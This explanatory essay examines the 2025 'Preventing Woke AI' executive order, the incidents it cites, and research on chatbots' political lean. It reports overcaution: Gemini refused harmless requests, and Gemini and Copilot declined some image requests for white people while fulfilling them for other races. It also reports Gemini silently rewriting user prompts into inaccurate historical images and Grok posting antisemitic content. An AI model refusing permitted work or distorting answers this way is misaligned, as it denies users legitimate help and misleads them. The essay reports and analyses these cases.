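# The conservative case for using federal purchasing against political bias in AI models

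## What does the order require, and which incidents does it cite?

US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that answer truthfully and take no ideological side. Critics use "woke" as a label for progressive positions on race, sex and gender. Conservative supporters of the order argue that AI companies build such positions into their products, that this distorts the answers, and that the government should not pay for such products.

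A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word in a sequence. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and other chatbots run on LLMs. After this initial training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant and shapes how it responds. They can also steer it without training through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software adds to whatever the user types. The order works entirely through federal procurement, the buying of goods and services by government agencies under contract, so a company that never sells an LLM to the government has no duties under it.

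### The text of the order

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with a statement of purpose. Its main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual name for programs that aim to widen the representation of women and minorities. Under the order, DEI in an AI system includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes are represented in the output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Hardly anyone would defend a product that suppresses facts, but incorporating a concept is a much vaguer fault, since a model that accurately explains critical race theory to a student has in some sense incorporated it.

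The order's binding part begins in section 3 with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to respond truthfully to requests for factual information or analysis, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user's prompt called for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

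Under that exception, a user who asks for a speech in favor of affirmative action can have one, because the user prompted the judgment. A developer can also apparently build in a slant, so long as users can readily find out about it. The order does not define "readily accessible," but it directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the order, to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Where practicable, OMB is to avoid requiring vendors to disclose the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which companies guard closely.

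Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought this made the order mild. "It doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda," he told the Associated Press, whose report ran as The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025). Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025) discussed the clause in similar terms in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded that a vendor who shows users the system prompt counts as neutral. Both men's reading is well supported for the ban on encoding judgments, but less so for the sentence on manipulated responses and the truth-seeking principle, neither of which has an exception for disclosure.

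The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance. The guidance had to account for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors comply in different ways. It also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Each new LLM contract must include the two principles, and a vendor that breaches them gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't and the agency terminates the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts as far as practicable.

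Rozenshtein also noticed that the order defines "agency" and "LLM" but not "DEI" or "woke". He thought the preamble and the rest read as if two different people had written them. This is a practical problem for vendors. On their own, sections 3 and 4 require honest answers and some paperwork, but if an agency reads them in light of section 1, a model could violate them by treating systemic racism as real.

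### Who shaped it

Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* credits the order's design to David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser. Sacks told reporters that of the ideologies at issue, "really DEI is the main one". Sacks consulted Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who had fought DEI programs at colleges and workplaces. Rufo recalls in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, that Sacks asked him several weeks before the signing how to define "woke AI" and which principles would keep the government from buying it.

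Rufo starts by observing that every AI company selects values for its models, whether it writes them down in a "constitution", as Anthropic does, or buries them in a trust-and-safety rubric. He concludes that the only open question is whose values a model will have. This is a better argument than the complaint that the models are broken, but it fits poorly with a rule that demands neutrality. Rufo also reads the order broadly, quoting the preamble's list of DEI concepts as if it were the test for what the federal government will refuse to buy.

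### The Gemini images

Oremus (2025), in *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, traces the complaint about political bias in AI to 2023, when social media users shared examples of ChatGPT endorsing affirmative action or refusing to write a poem praising Trump. The complaint became famous with Google's release in February 2024, which, according to the Associated Press, was the focus of much of the anger among Sacks and his fellow investors.

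That month Google let its Gemini app make pictures of people. Within three weeks the X account @EndofWokeness had posted the results of some simple requests, which The Washington Post (2024) described. For "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", Gemini returned a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial-era clothes. A request for a Viking produced a non-white man and a Black woman, and a request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Other users got a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Elon Musk, the owner of X, spread the pictures, and the New York Post put one on its front page.

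On Wednesday, February 21, Google conceded that the tool was "missing the mark". The next morning it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, and on Friday a senior vice president published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan called the pictures "embarrassing and wrong", apologized, and named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests, wrongly treating them as sensitive.

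Google chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, Fortune (2024) reported. That August, Google began to bring back pictures of people, first for paying users, with a newer image model it announced in *New in Gemini*.

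Raghavan did not explain what the tuning involved. One common technique is to rewrite the user's request without showing them the change. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) found that when they asked OpenAI's image tool Dall·E for "a group of rich people", a language model expanded the request into a long description that began with "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people". When they asked 20 times for "a successful person", with no hidden mention of diversity, every picture showed a man who appeared young and white, which is the kind of problem such rewriting is meant to correct.

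*Google's Culture of Fear*, Solana's article in the online magazine Pirate Wires, gives the fullest account of Gemini, based on interviews with unnamed Google employees. According to them, Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model used only to rewrite requests for diversity, so that "an auto mechanic" became several mechanics of specified races and sexes. Gemini then sent the rewritten request to the image generator. Google had trained the smaller model on examples that a third model generated from a diversity policy several pages long. The employees also said that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before the launch.

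The order's one sentence on the same episode states that the model changed the race or sex of historical figures because "it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy". Much of this matches what Google has admitted. People at Google decided that pictures should show a range of people, and engineers tuned the product accordingly, which led it to produce inaccurate pictures.

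The disagreement is over the word "prioritize", because a company prioritizes diversity over accuracy only if it weighs the two and chooses diversity. Raghavan writes that Google failed to allow for the exceptions, and that a request set in a particular historical context should "absolutely" get an accurate picture. If Solana's sources are right about the warnings, the order's wording looks much fairer, because a team that launches with a known fault of this kind has made a choice. But the sources are anonymous and the article is openly hostile to Google's DEI culture. Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, cite named witnesses, who say the failure grew out of a company culture that put DEI above excellence. The most prominent of them, Shaun Maguire, worked in Google's investment arm and left in 2019, so he can describe the culture he saw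 but not how Google built Gemini.

It is also unclear whether the behavior was "trained." Rozenshtein blames a clumsy system prompt. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested to The Washington Post that Google might be adding terms to users' requests or ranking images with darker skin tones higher. Only Solana describes a component that Google trained for the purpose. The difference matters to a buyer because a vendor can disclose or replace an instruction far more easily than it can undo training.

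The Gemini example also doesn't match the rule it introduces, because the order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses" and the pictures came from Imagen 2, an image model. The order required OMB's guidance to specify factors for deciding whether to apply the principles to other kinds of models. If Solana is right, a language model caused the problem in the step before the image model drew anything.

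### The refused images and the "misgendering" answer

The order's second example is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. The order doesn't name the model. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government*, repeats the other two examples but omits this one. The closest match is two tests Fox News Digital ran at the time of the Gemini affair.

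Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes the earlier test, in which a reporter asked Gemini for a picture of a Black person. Gemini declined, but offered and then supplied images that "celebrate the diversity and achievement of Black people". When the reporter requested similar images of other groups, Gemini complied for Native Americans and Asians but was "hesitant" for white people, on the grounds that the media had historically favored them. Raghavan's explanation covers this only in part, because a model that was merely too cautious should have balked at these requests for every race, not just for white people.

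Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* describes the later test, which put the request to four chatbots. Gemini again avoided showing white people. Microsoft's Copilot fulfilled the requests for other races but called the prompt about white people too vague, and still produced nothing after several rewordings. ChatGPT drew Black, Hispanic and Asian people playing music and doing science, but for white people it drew planets, books and a DNA helix. Meta AI complied for every race, although it had earlier refused to show a white person.

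The failure therefore happened in more than one product, and the public record doesn't establish which one the drafters meant. Their phrase "another AI model", taken literally, excludes Gemini and points to Copilot. But Gemini fits the description at least as well, and if they meant Gemini, all three of the order's examples come from one product in one month.

The third example is easier to trace. On February 24, 2024, an X user called The Rabbit Hole posted Gemini's reply when asked whether it was okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, by referring to her as a man, if doing so would stop a nuclear apocalypse. The New American, a conservative magazine, reproduced the post. Gemini began with a flat no. *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (The Week, 2024) gives a longer version of the reply, in which Gemini went on to call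 the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer". The order includes the no but leaves out the hedging. Rufo went further in a post on the day of the signing, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, where he said the model had argued that misgendering was worse than a nuclear apocalypse.

Even with the hedging, the answer is bad, because the model applied a rule of politeness without weighing it against nuclear war. But it is poor evidence of a developer's agenda, because Musk's own chatbot Grok, which he promoted as anti-woke, gave almost the same reply. "It's never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone," it told one user, according to the Daily Dot (2024), though others got a more nuanced answer. Robertson, in *The White House orders tech companies to make AI bigoted again*, objects that the question was about ethics,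 not fact. That puts it outside the truth-seeking principle, and the neutrality principle bans encoded judgments only where a developer encoded them intentionally.

The three incidents show that commercial models can fail in the way conservatives describe, and Google's explanation confirms that a design choice can be the cause. They reveal little about how often this happens, because people post the screenshots that shock them and nobody counted the ordinary answers. Marc Andreessen, the investor and Trump adviser, said that Google's system in effect had a rule that "Everybody has to be Black", but when a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man before the shutdown, it produced white people. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) also found the same historical errors in Meta's image tool, so the problem was not limited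 to Google.

The examples were also about 17 months old when Trump signed the order, and all of them lean the same way. Earlier in July 2025, Grok had posted antisemitic tirades, which its maker xAI blamed partly on an instruction to be "maximally based", as Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reported. The drafters did not use this more recent case of a developer's instructions distorting a model's answers. Estimating how often models lean, and in which direction, requires asking many models the same questions many times.

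## Do chatbots lean left, and did their developers intend it?

David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, has run tests of that kind since the first weeks of ChatGPT. People use results like his to support three separate claims: that chatbots lean left, that the lean is large in ordinary use, and that developers put it there on purpose. There is strong evidence that chatbots lean left, but the measured size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions, and there is little evidence that developers intended it.

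### Rozado's studies

Rozado first gave the January 9, 2023 release of ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, questionnaires such as the Political Compass that place respondents on a left-right scale. Fourteen of them put its answers left of center. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published the results. Its press release, *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), adds that ChatGPT flagged negative comments as hateful when they were about some demographic groups but not others. Rozado also spent $300 on computing to fine-tune a related model into "RightWingGPT", which gave conservative answers.

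For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each. He sent each question separately with its permitted answers, usually encouraging the model to pick one, and used another model to match each reply to an option. On the Political Compass, which has two scales from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on social questions. Nearly all the other tests also placed the models left of center. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist, and Rozado could not explain why.

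Rozado also tested five base models, which are LLMs before any fine-tuning, but he calls the results inconclusive. The models scored near the center, which seems to suggest that the lean comes from fine-tuning. But base models continue text and are bad at answering questions. On average, 42% of their replies were unusable, a human rater agreed with the automatic matching of replies to test answers only 56% of the time, and the final scores looked much like those from random answers.

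Questionnaires can also mislead. A much-reported 2023 paper asked ChatGPT for its own views and those of the average Democrat and Republican. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* reports that when a critic swapped the order of the two parties, ChatGPT's "opinions" mostly matched the Republican's. Rozado's tests are more robust because he randomly varied the wording around each question and the scores barely changed between repeats. He accepts another objection, that ordinary users don't make a chatbot choose from a list of answers.

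He answered with *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (January 2025), which combines four measurements of 20 conversational models. One compares the models' language with that of Congress. Rozado took congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022 and extracted the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. He then counted those phrases in thousands of texts that the models wrote about policy and public figures. A model's score is the statistical distance between its phrase frequencies and the Democrats', minus the distance between its frequencies and the Republicans', so a negative score means its language is closer to the Democrats'.

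Every conversational model scored on the Democratic side. Rozado tested the scoring method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the scores correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. The zero point between the two parties is more doubtful, because he notes that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, and his own RightWingGPT scored only slightly Republican.

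The other three measurements are simpler:

- **Policy recommendations.** Each model wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning views predominated in every conversational model.
- **Sentiment.** Each model wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and GPT-4o-mini rated the tone as −1, 0 or 1. The models tended to be warmer about figures on the left.
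- **Orientation tests.** Rozado gave each model three of the questionnaires ten times, and the conversational models again averaged left of center.

Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge is a weakness, but it doesn't obviously favor Rozado's conclusion. A judge that leans left might rate left-leaning text as centrist and so understate the chatbots' lean.

Rozado combined the four measures by converting each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a model and the average, and taking the mean. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked least biased, followed by xAI's Grok Beta, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7b, Zephyr 7B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even these leaned moderately left. GPT-4o ranked 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked last. Google therefore made both the least and the most biased models on the list, which is evidence against inferring a model's politics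 from its maker's culture. Rozado cautions that a different mix of methods could produce a different ranking.

In the 2024 paper, he writes that the results "should not be interpreted as evidence" that companies deliberately inject political preferences into their models. He suggests that the lean may be a by-product of the instructions companies give to annotators, the workers who write and rate example answers, or of the norms those workers take for granted. In the 2025 report, he adds that annotators may guess at what their employer wants.

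He wants developers to aim for factual accuracy and keep models from taking sides on lawful value questions that divide the public. He also wants companies to disclose measured bias, independent groups to monitor it, and governments to consider procurement policies with criteria for transparency and reducing bias. He proposed this six months before Trump signed the order.

### How large is the lean in ordinary use?

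Asking the public avoids the problem of researchers or models labeling the text. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a survey by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. For 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw one in seven. This agreement is probably the best evidence that the lean is real, because Democrats have no obvious reason to invent it.

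OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's came second, despite Grok's anti-woke marketing. On average, people could not distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's answers from neutral ones. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and of higher quality. Hall concedes that perception is an imperfect measure, since people may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted.

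Schaul (2026) put the survey's questions to newer models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for The Washington Post in June 2026. He told each model to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, then classified the answers by hand as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care.

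The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often the other models gave only the left side: in 70% of answers for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only the left side in 7%. OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context.

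Anthropic's objection matters a great deal. A critic of the Post's article reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing its constraints one after another. With the Post's instructions in place, the rerun gave a similar figure for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude.

Share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Original test | Without the word limit | Without any system prompt | Also without fringe questions |
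|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% (the Post's figure) | 62% | 34% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% (the Post's figure) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 0% |

The system prompt set a word limit and a reading level and gave some minor instructions, including one not to give "the essay" a title. That instruction seemed to affect the results more than the reading level did, perhaps because it called the answer an essay and essays usually argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error. The last column includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats support the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans support the right-leaning one. This excludes, for example, whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a chatbot's saying no is poor evidence that it leans left.

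But a chatbot's answers can mention both sides and still consistently favor one, so the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers more strictly. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, and 21.1% did not treat right-leaning arguments substantively. Judged as a whole, 67.4% of its answers were left of center, but only 10.5% were solidly so. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed some preference for the left, but judged as a whole, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were center-left.

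The judges came from the same two companies as the models they graded. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, which is reassuring about the simple categories but less so about the finer ones. So the Post's 80% is a poor estimate of what users see, though a lean remains under fairer conditions. For GPT-5.5, that lean is mild but frequent.

OpenAI's own figures are much lower. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

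- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering one side only
- refusing without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the balance of the models' answers more than conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't measure how often answers about politics are biased, which is what critics want to know. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, disputed the idea that bias appears mainly under emotionally charged prompts. Its researchers said they got biased answers from neutral prompts, such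 as a request to name in one word the party more responsible for that year's government shutdown.

Tests that force a model to choose produce the most lopsided results. *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, October 2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers. OpenAI objected that the results don't show how ChatGPT answers its users, because Convovo had used an interface meant for developers.

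Results differ on everyday writing tasks. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. According to the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), most models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The political middle is different in the United States, so texts that look centrist in Sweden may not look centrist to Americans.

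Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a similar gap within one country. He gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire, and they clustered left of the average member of parliament. He then asked leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, using the government's short summaries. The eight that gave enough answers agreed most with parties of the center and center-right. On the questionnaire, these eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party, but on the referenda they agreed with the centrist party 22 points more.

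This may have little to do with ideology. Grok and Mistral voted no on most proposals, both progressive and conservative. Since left-wing parties back change more often, a model that usually votes no will agree with them less. Eight models are a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to predict a chatbot's practical advice from its score on a political orientation test.

### Where does the lean come from?

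The simplest explanation for the left lean is the training text. Rozado cites evidence that Wikipedia leans somewhat left, as do journalists and academics, but he thinks these sources make up only a small part of that text. Three of his four methods found a slight left lean in base models. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The base version of Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 and the fine-tuned version 26.1, which suggests that fine-tuning added almost nothing to Qwen's lean. However, the scale itself seems to tilt left, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced response 15.5.

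Barmettler favors fine-tuning as the explanation, citing other research in which base models started near the center and moved left during instruction training. He also found that a model's country of origin did not predict its position, which counts against a popular conservative explanation, the politics of Silicon Valley staff. Public's *Anti-Religious “Effective Altruism” Behind AI’s Persistent And Pervasive Left-Wing Bias*, which features the author Wynton Hall, attributes the bias in its headline to a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI. Staff views could well influence which answers a company considers moderate, but they don't easily explain why China's DeepSeek gave left-only answers almost as often as GPT-5.5 did, unless Chinese developers trained their models on American chatbots' output. Rozado raised that possibility for models in general, but doubted that it could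 explain the results for every model he tested.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from training models to be harmless and honest. An honest model reports the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which can look left-wing in current politics. He cites research in which training for truthfulness increased the lean. The order's truth-seeking principle would therefore require some of the answers on these topics that critics measure as bias.

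This can't be the full explanation, because no scientific consensus settles whether to abolish the electoral college or the death penalty. Hagendorff's account of harmlessness is also a weaker defense than he intends, because it is close to the conservative complaint. He writes that developers build in concern for harm and fairness, which liberals emphasize, and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Calling the lean "inevitable" also doesn't fit the evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly gave both sides and a plain instruction made other models more neutral.

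The critic who reran the Post's test offers a more speculative explanation. Companies train hardest against racist and antisemitic output because it causes the worst scandals. Online, such material often appears alongside praise for Trump and links to ordinary Republican sites, so training a model to avoid it may also steer the model away from pro-Trump and Republican content. The resulting lean would be unintended, though no one seems to have tested this explanation directly.

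A developer's intent is the hardest thing to establish from a model's answers. Gab says it built its Arya model on "conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. If a company that wants a conservative chatbot can get that result, a left-leaning answer from an OpenAI or Anthropic model is weak evidence of what its developers wanted.

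The clearest signs of steering in recent text models point to the right. The Decoder notes that Grok otherwise leaned left in the Post's test but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Musk's own. It infers that someone intervened. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Google provides an example on the other side, since it deliberately tuned Gemini's 2024 pictures for diversity, though it did not intend the absurd results.

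Conservatives can fairly reply that a developer that knows about a lean, could reduce it cheaply and releases the model anyway has at least decided to accept it. Rozado moved a model to the right for $300, and Google's latest model shows that a large company can present both sides in nearly every answer. But tolerating a lean is different from designing one, and the order's ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do intentionally. OpenAI's published rules for its models call for objectivity by default, which is some evidence against a deliberate slant, though the rules only state the company's aims. The instructions that companies give their annotators would be better evidence, but outsiders seldom see them.

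## Why use purchasing instead of regulation, and does the argument hold?

A conservative who accepts that nobody planned the lean can still object to the government's paying for it. Sacks treated the issue as one of purchasing from the start. The argument, which combines the order with Rufo's article in City Journal, has four steps:

1. Developers cannot avoid choosing values for their models. This is Rufo's starting point.
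2. A buyer may specify what it buys. The order adds a promise of restraint: the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market, but it has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.
3. Federal contracts are large enough to move the whole market. Rufo calls this "the theory behind the executive order".
4. What developers decide in the next few years will shape what billions of people read. This is Rufo's reason for acting now.

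Few critics dispute the claim about values, but Rufo's evidence for his example, Anthropic, is weaker. He writes that the company's constitution contains "several concepts borrowed from critical race theory" but doesn't name them. He also writes that many people consider Anthropic's AI the most left-wing, but Claude was less slanted than OpenAI's leading model in both Rozado's ranking and the Post's test.

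### Restraint or influence?

Purchasing has advantages for an administration that mostly opposes AI regulation. The president can set contract terms without Congress, and a company that dislikes the terms can still sell to other customers. Agencies also have an ordinary reason to want impartial tools, since people of every political view pay for what federal agencies write and rely on it.

This modest case doesn't depend on influencing the wider market, but Rufo's does. He writes that companies remain free to choose any ideology, yet he credits Trump and his team with having "shifted the direction of artificial intelligence away from woke". Brookings quotes Trump as saying, when he announced the policy, "Once and for all, we are getting rid of woke." A purchasing rule can do that only by changing the products that everyone else uses, which would mean the government had steered private products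 without calling it regulation. If those products don't change, the order protects federal employees from slanted answers but does nothing for the billions of readers.

Defenders can reply that every large customer affects its suppliers, and that presidents have long used contracts to change how companies behave. Executive Order 11246, for example, required federal contractors to take affirmative action in employment from 1965 until Trump revoked it in January 2025. That is a fair answer to anyone who objects to using contracts this way at all. But the 1965 order governed hiring, while the AI order governs the political content of a product's answers, which the Constitution gives the government much less power to control.

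It is also doubtful that the government buys enough AI to have the effect Rufo expects. He writes that it is often the largest customer of big technology firms, but gives no figures for AI. According to *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, the Pentagon is by far the government's biggest spender on AI. In July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, according to Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation in RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict*. Investment isn't revenue, but the gap suggests that the big developers could survive without the contracts. Still, pressure can work without much money. One critic in an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat expected "massive influence",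 especially because tech companies were already giving in to the administration's other demands.

Whether the public's chatbots change depends on how vendors comply. The Brennan Center expects that if a company alters its model to satisfy an agency, a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change will probably get much the same answer as an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency. But a company can instead write a separate system prompt for its government customers, which is cheaper than retraining and leaves the public product unchanged. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, a plain instruction to be neutral was enough to make models' answers seem less biased.

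Events since the order was signed don't settle whether the argument holds. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias later in 2025, perhaps partly because of the order, although Brannon writes that developers had spent the past year building such tests. OpenAI's models still leaned left in 2026.

Rufo's opponents agree that the stakes are high. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says that 60% of Americans get information from LLMs, and treats this as a reason to keep the government out. Rufo's urgency is less convincing, because developers replace their models often and can retrain them cheaply, as Rozado showed, so a company can reverse an early choice of values. High stakes also make it more dangerous to use federal purchasing this way, because a later president could keep the order's mechanism and name different dogmas. Even R Street, a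 free-market think tank that otherwise welcomed the administration's AI plan, warned of government overreach.

### Is the standard one-sided, or impossible?

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, told Oremus that the order isn't neutral, since it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, made a similar charge in letters to the heads of Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, which Senator Markey's office (2025) published the day the order was signed. He cited a May 2025 post in which Grok wrote that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right", and complained that congressional Republicans had stayed silent. A chatbot's remark about its own training is poor evidence, but the charge of selective outrage does fit the order, because its drafters left out Grok's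 antisemitic posts.

Supporters reply that the binding sentence also covers right-wing dogmas, because it forbids manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas" and mentions DEI only as an example. That is correct on the wording alone, but it would be more convincing if the preamble gave even one right-wing example. In his letters, Markey also calls the complaint about bias "factually baseless". That goes too far, because many tests have found a left lean.

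Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, told Oremus that political neutrality in an AI model is "not a thing". Her example was gun control. An answer halfway between the two parties may strike a Texan as liberal and a New Yorker as conservative, and it would look radical in France or Malaysia, where people take strict gun laws for granted. Rufo's premise that every model has built-in values seems to support her point.

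Rufo's premise and the order's demand are compatible only if a model can have values and still be neutral, like a judge who values hearing both sides by the same rules. Brannon, who supports the order's aim, wants the government to measure this kind of neutrality instead of decreeing it. He recommends a test that Anthropic built from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and published for others to use. Each pair asks the same question from opposing political perspectives, and the test compares the depth, engagement and quality of analysis in the two answers. The tester can therefore check whether the model helped one side more than the other without knowing where the political center lies.

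That addresses most of Chowdhury's example, but someone must still choose the topics and decide which positions to pair. Equal treatment also conflicts with the order's truthfulness requirement when one side has its facts wrong.

### Conditions on speech

Markey called the order "patently unconstitutional", but more careful critics make narrower claims. EFF accepts that the First Amendment allows the government to limit its purchases to services that reflect its own views, but objects to its using that power to influence what the public can get. Jain told Oremus that the government has some latitude over the products it buys, as long as any limits on speech relate to what it uses the products for.

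The Supreme Court has drawn much the same line. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it allowed the government to bar federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, because the restriction applied only to the work the government paid for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the requirement also affected what the groups said outside the funded work.

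A requirement that applies only to the model an agency buys looks like the abortion rule, but a demand that the company also change its public chatbot would look like the prostitution rule. Rufo's theory therefore creates a legal risk for the order. The more openly supporters describe contracts as a way to change everyone's AI, the more evidence a company has if it wants to sue, although a court would probably give more weight to the contract's terms and officials' conduct than to an outside adviser's hopes.

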